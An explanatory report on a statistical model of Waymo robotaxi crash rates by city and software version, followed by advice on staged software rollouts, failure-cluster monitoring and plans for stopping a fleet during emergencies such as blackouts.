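The insurance study *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies shared effects to Waymo's record of 648 crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The study counts every relevant report under the Standing General Order, so many of the crashes were minor.

The model assumes that crashes follow a Poisson distribution with a rate λ for each city, software version and period. In simplified form,

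log λ = baseline + road and weather conditions + city effect + version effect + city-version effect.

The last three terms are *random effects*, which the model estimates by assuming that most cities and versions are fairly similar. If a version is worse than the others, its effect raises the expected crash rate in every city that uses it.

The study also calculates a simpler estimate for each city by blending the city's own crash rate with the overall rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles. The more data a city has, the more weight its own rate gets. Phoenix's own rate was 2.9 and had a weight of 46%, so its estimate was 4.4. Austin's own rate was 10.2, but the city had so few miles that this rate had a weight of only 12%, and its estimate was 6.1. Austin's mileage may also be too low, because the study splits mileage among cities by their share of Waymo's past total, which probably understates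 recent driving in a newer market.

Predictions improved greatly when the model allowed crash rates to differ between cities. The researcher left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model with one rate for all cities had a total score of −133, while the models with city effects scored between −28 and −30 (closer to zero is better). A more elaborate city-effects model, which relied more on data from cities with similar roads and traffic, did no better than one that ignored those similarities. Simulations suggest that it would take about 12 cities to reliably detect an advantage for the more elaborate model.

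The study's forecasts for new cities look much too low. Its median forecasts were 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, while the four existing cities had between 2.9 and 10.2. The gap is probably there because the published formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the main version, that effect multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would raise the forecasts to roughly 4, 6 and 7.

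Public data also contain little information about software versions. One version label covers about 99% of the crashes, so it probably includes many updates, some perhaps safer than others. The model also has no shared effect for individual days, so it would not represent a blackout. The model is still a better starting point than a single national rate, and a company could fill both gaps with its own release dates and mileage.

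### Releasing updates, watching for clusters and stopping

A company can limit the damage from a new fault by installing an update on a few cars first. Suppose the fleet meets 100,000 red lights a day and an update adds a fault that causes one failure per 10,000 red lights. If the whole fleet gets the update, it will have ten additional failures a day, or about 31 in all if the company needs three days after the first failure to withdraw the update. If 1% of cars get the update, the first failure will take ten days on average to appear, and an average of 0.3 more will follow before the company withdraws the update.

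The trial has to run long enough for this to work. At 1,000 red lights a day, the company needs 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from this fault. The trial would usually miss a fault that causes one failure in a million, or one that needs an unusual trigger, such as a blackout, or a school bus if the trial takes place in the summer holidays. The company has to test for those cases with replayed recordings and simulated emergencies.

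The cars with the new software version should drive in the same cities and on the same days as a comparison group with the old one. Rain or a power cut will then affect both groups, so the company is less likely to blame the update for problems caused by outside conditions. Comparing the new version this week with the old version last week doesn't control for those conditions.

Monitoring should detect clusters of failures as well as a rising average. If a fleet's failures are independent and average one a day, five or more will occur on only about one day a year. With the shared daily factor in the table, that happens on about 24 days a year. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce alarms but could hide the shared causes that the company most needs to find. A better alarm would also take into account whether failures share a type, place or software version, and how quickly they follow one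 another. In the independent fleet, a failure would be followed by at least two more within an hour only about once every three years.

Companies should have a separate alarm for the length of the queue for remote help. Trouble in San Francisco built up over hours, and Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. In the earlier example, a company could stop accepting new trips once requests approached 40 a minute, before a long queue formed. Cummings wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Those backups would need separate staff and communications so that they don't fail along with the main service.

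A company should decide in advance which conditions will make it stop operating, because the pressure to continue is greatest during an emergency. It can often stop only the affected activity, as Waymo did with freeway driving, or withdraw one software version. The maker of privately owned supervised cars may be able to disable the driving feature or restrict where it works. If nobody knows the cause and failures are spreading, a wider stop makes sense.

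Stopping a fleet also carries risk, as when cars were stranded on Wuhan's ring road. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, but that takes time and working cars. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes idling Waymos that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. A stopping plan therefore has to work when roads are full, phone networks are unreliable and many cars need help at once.
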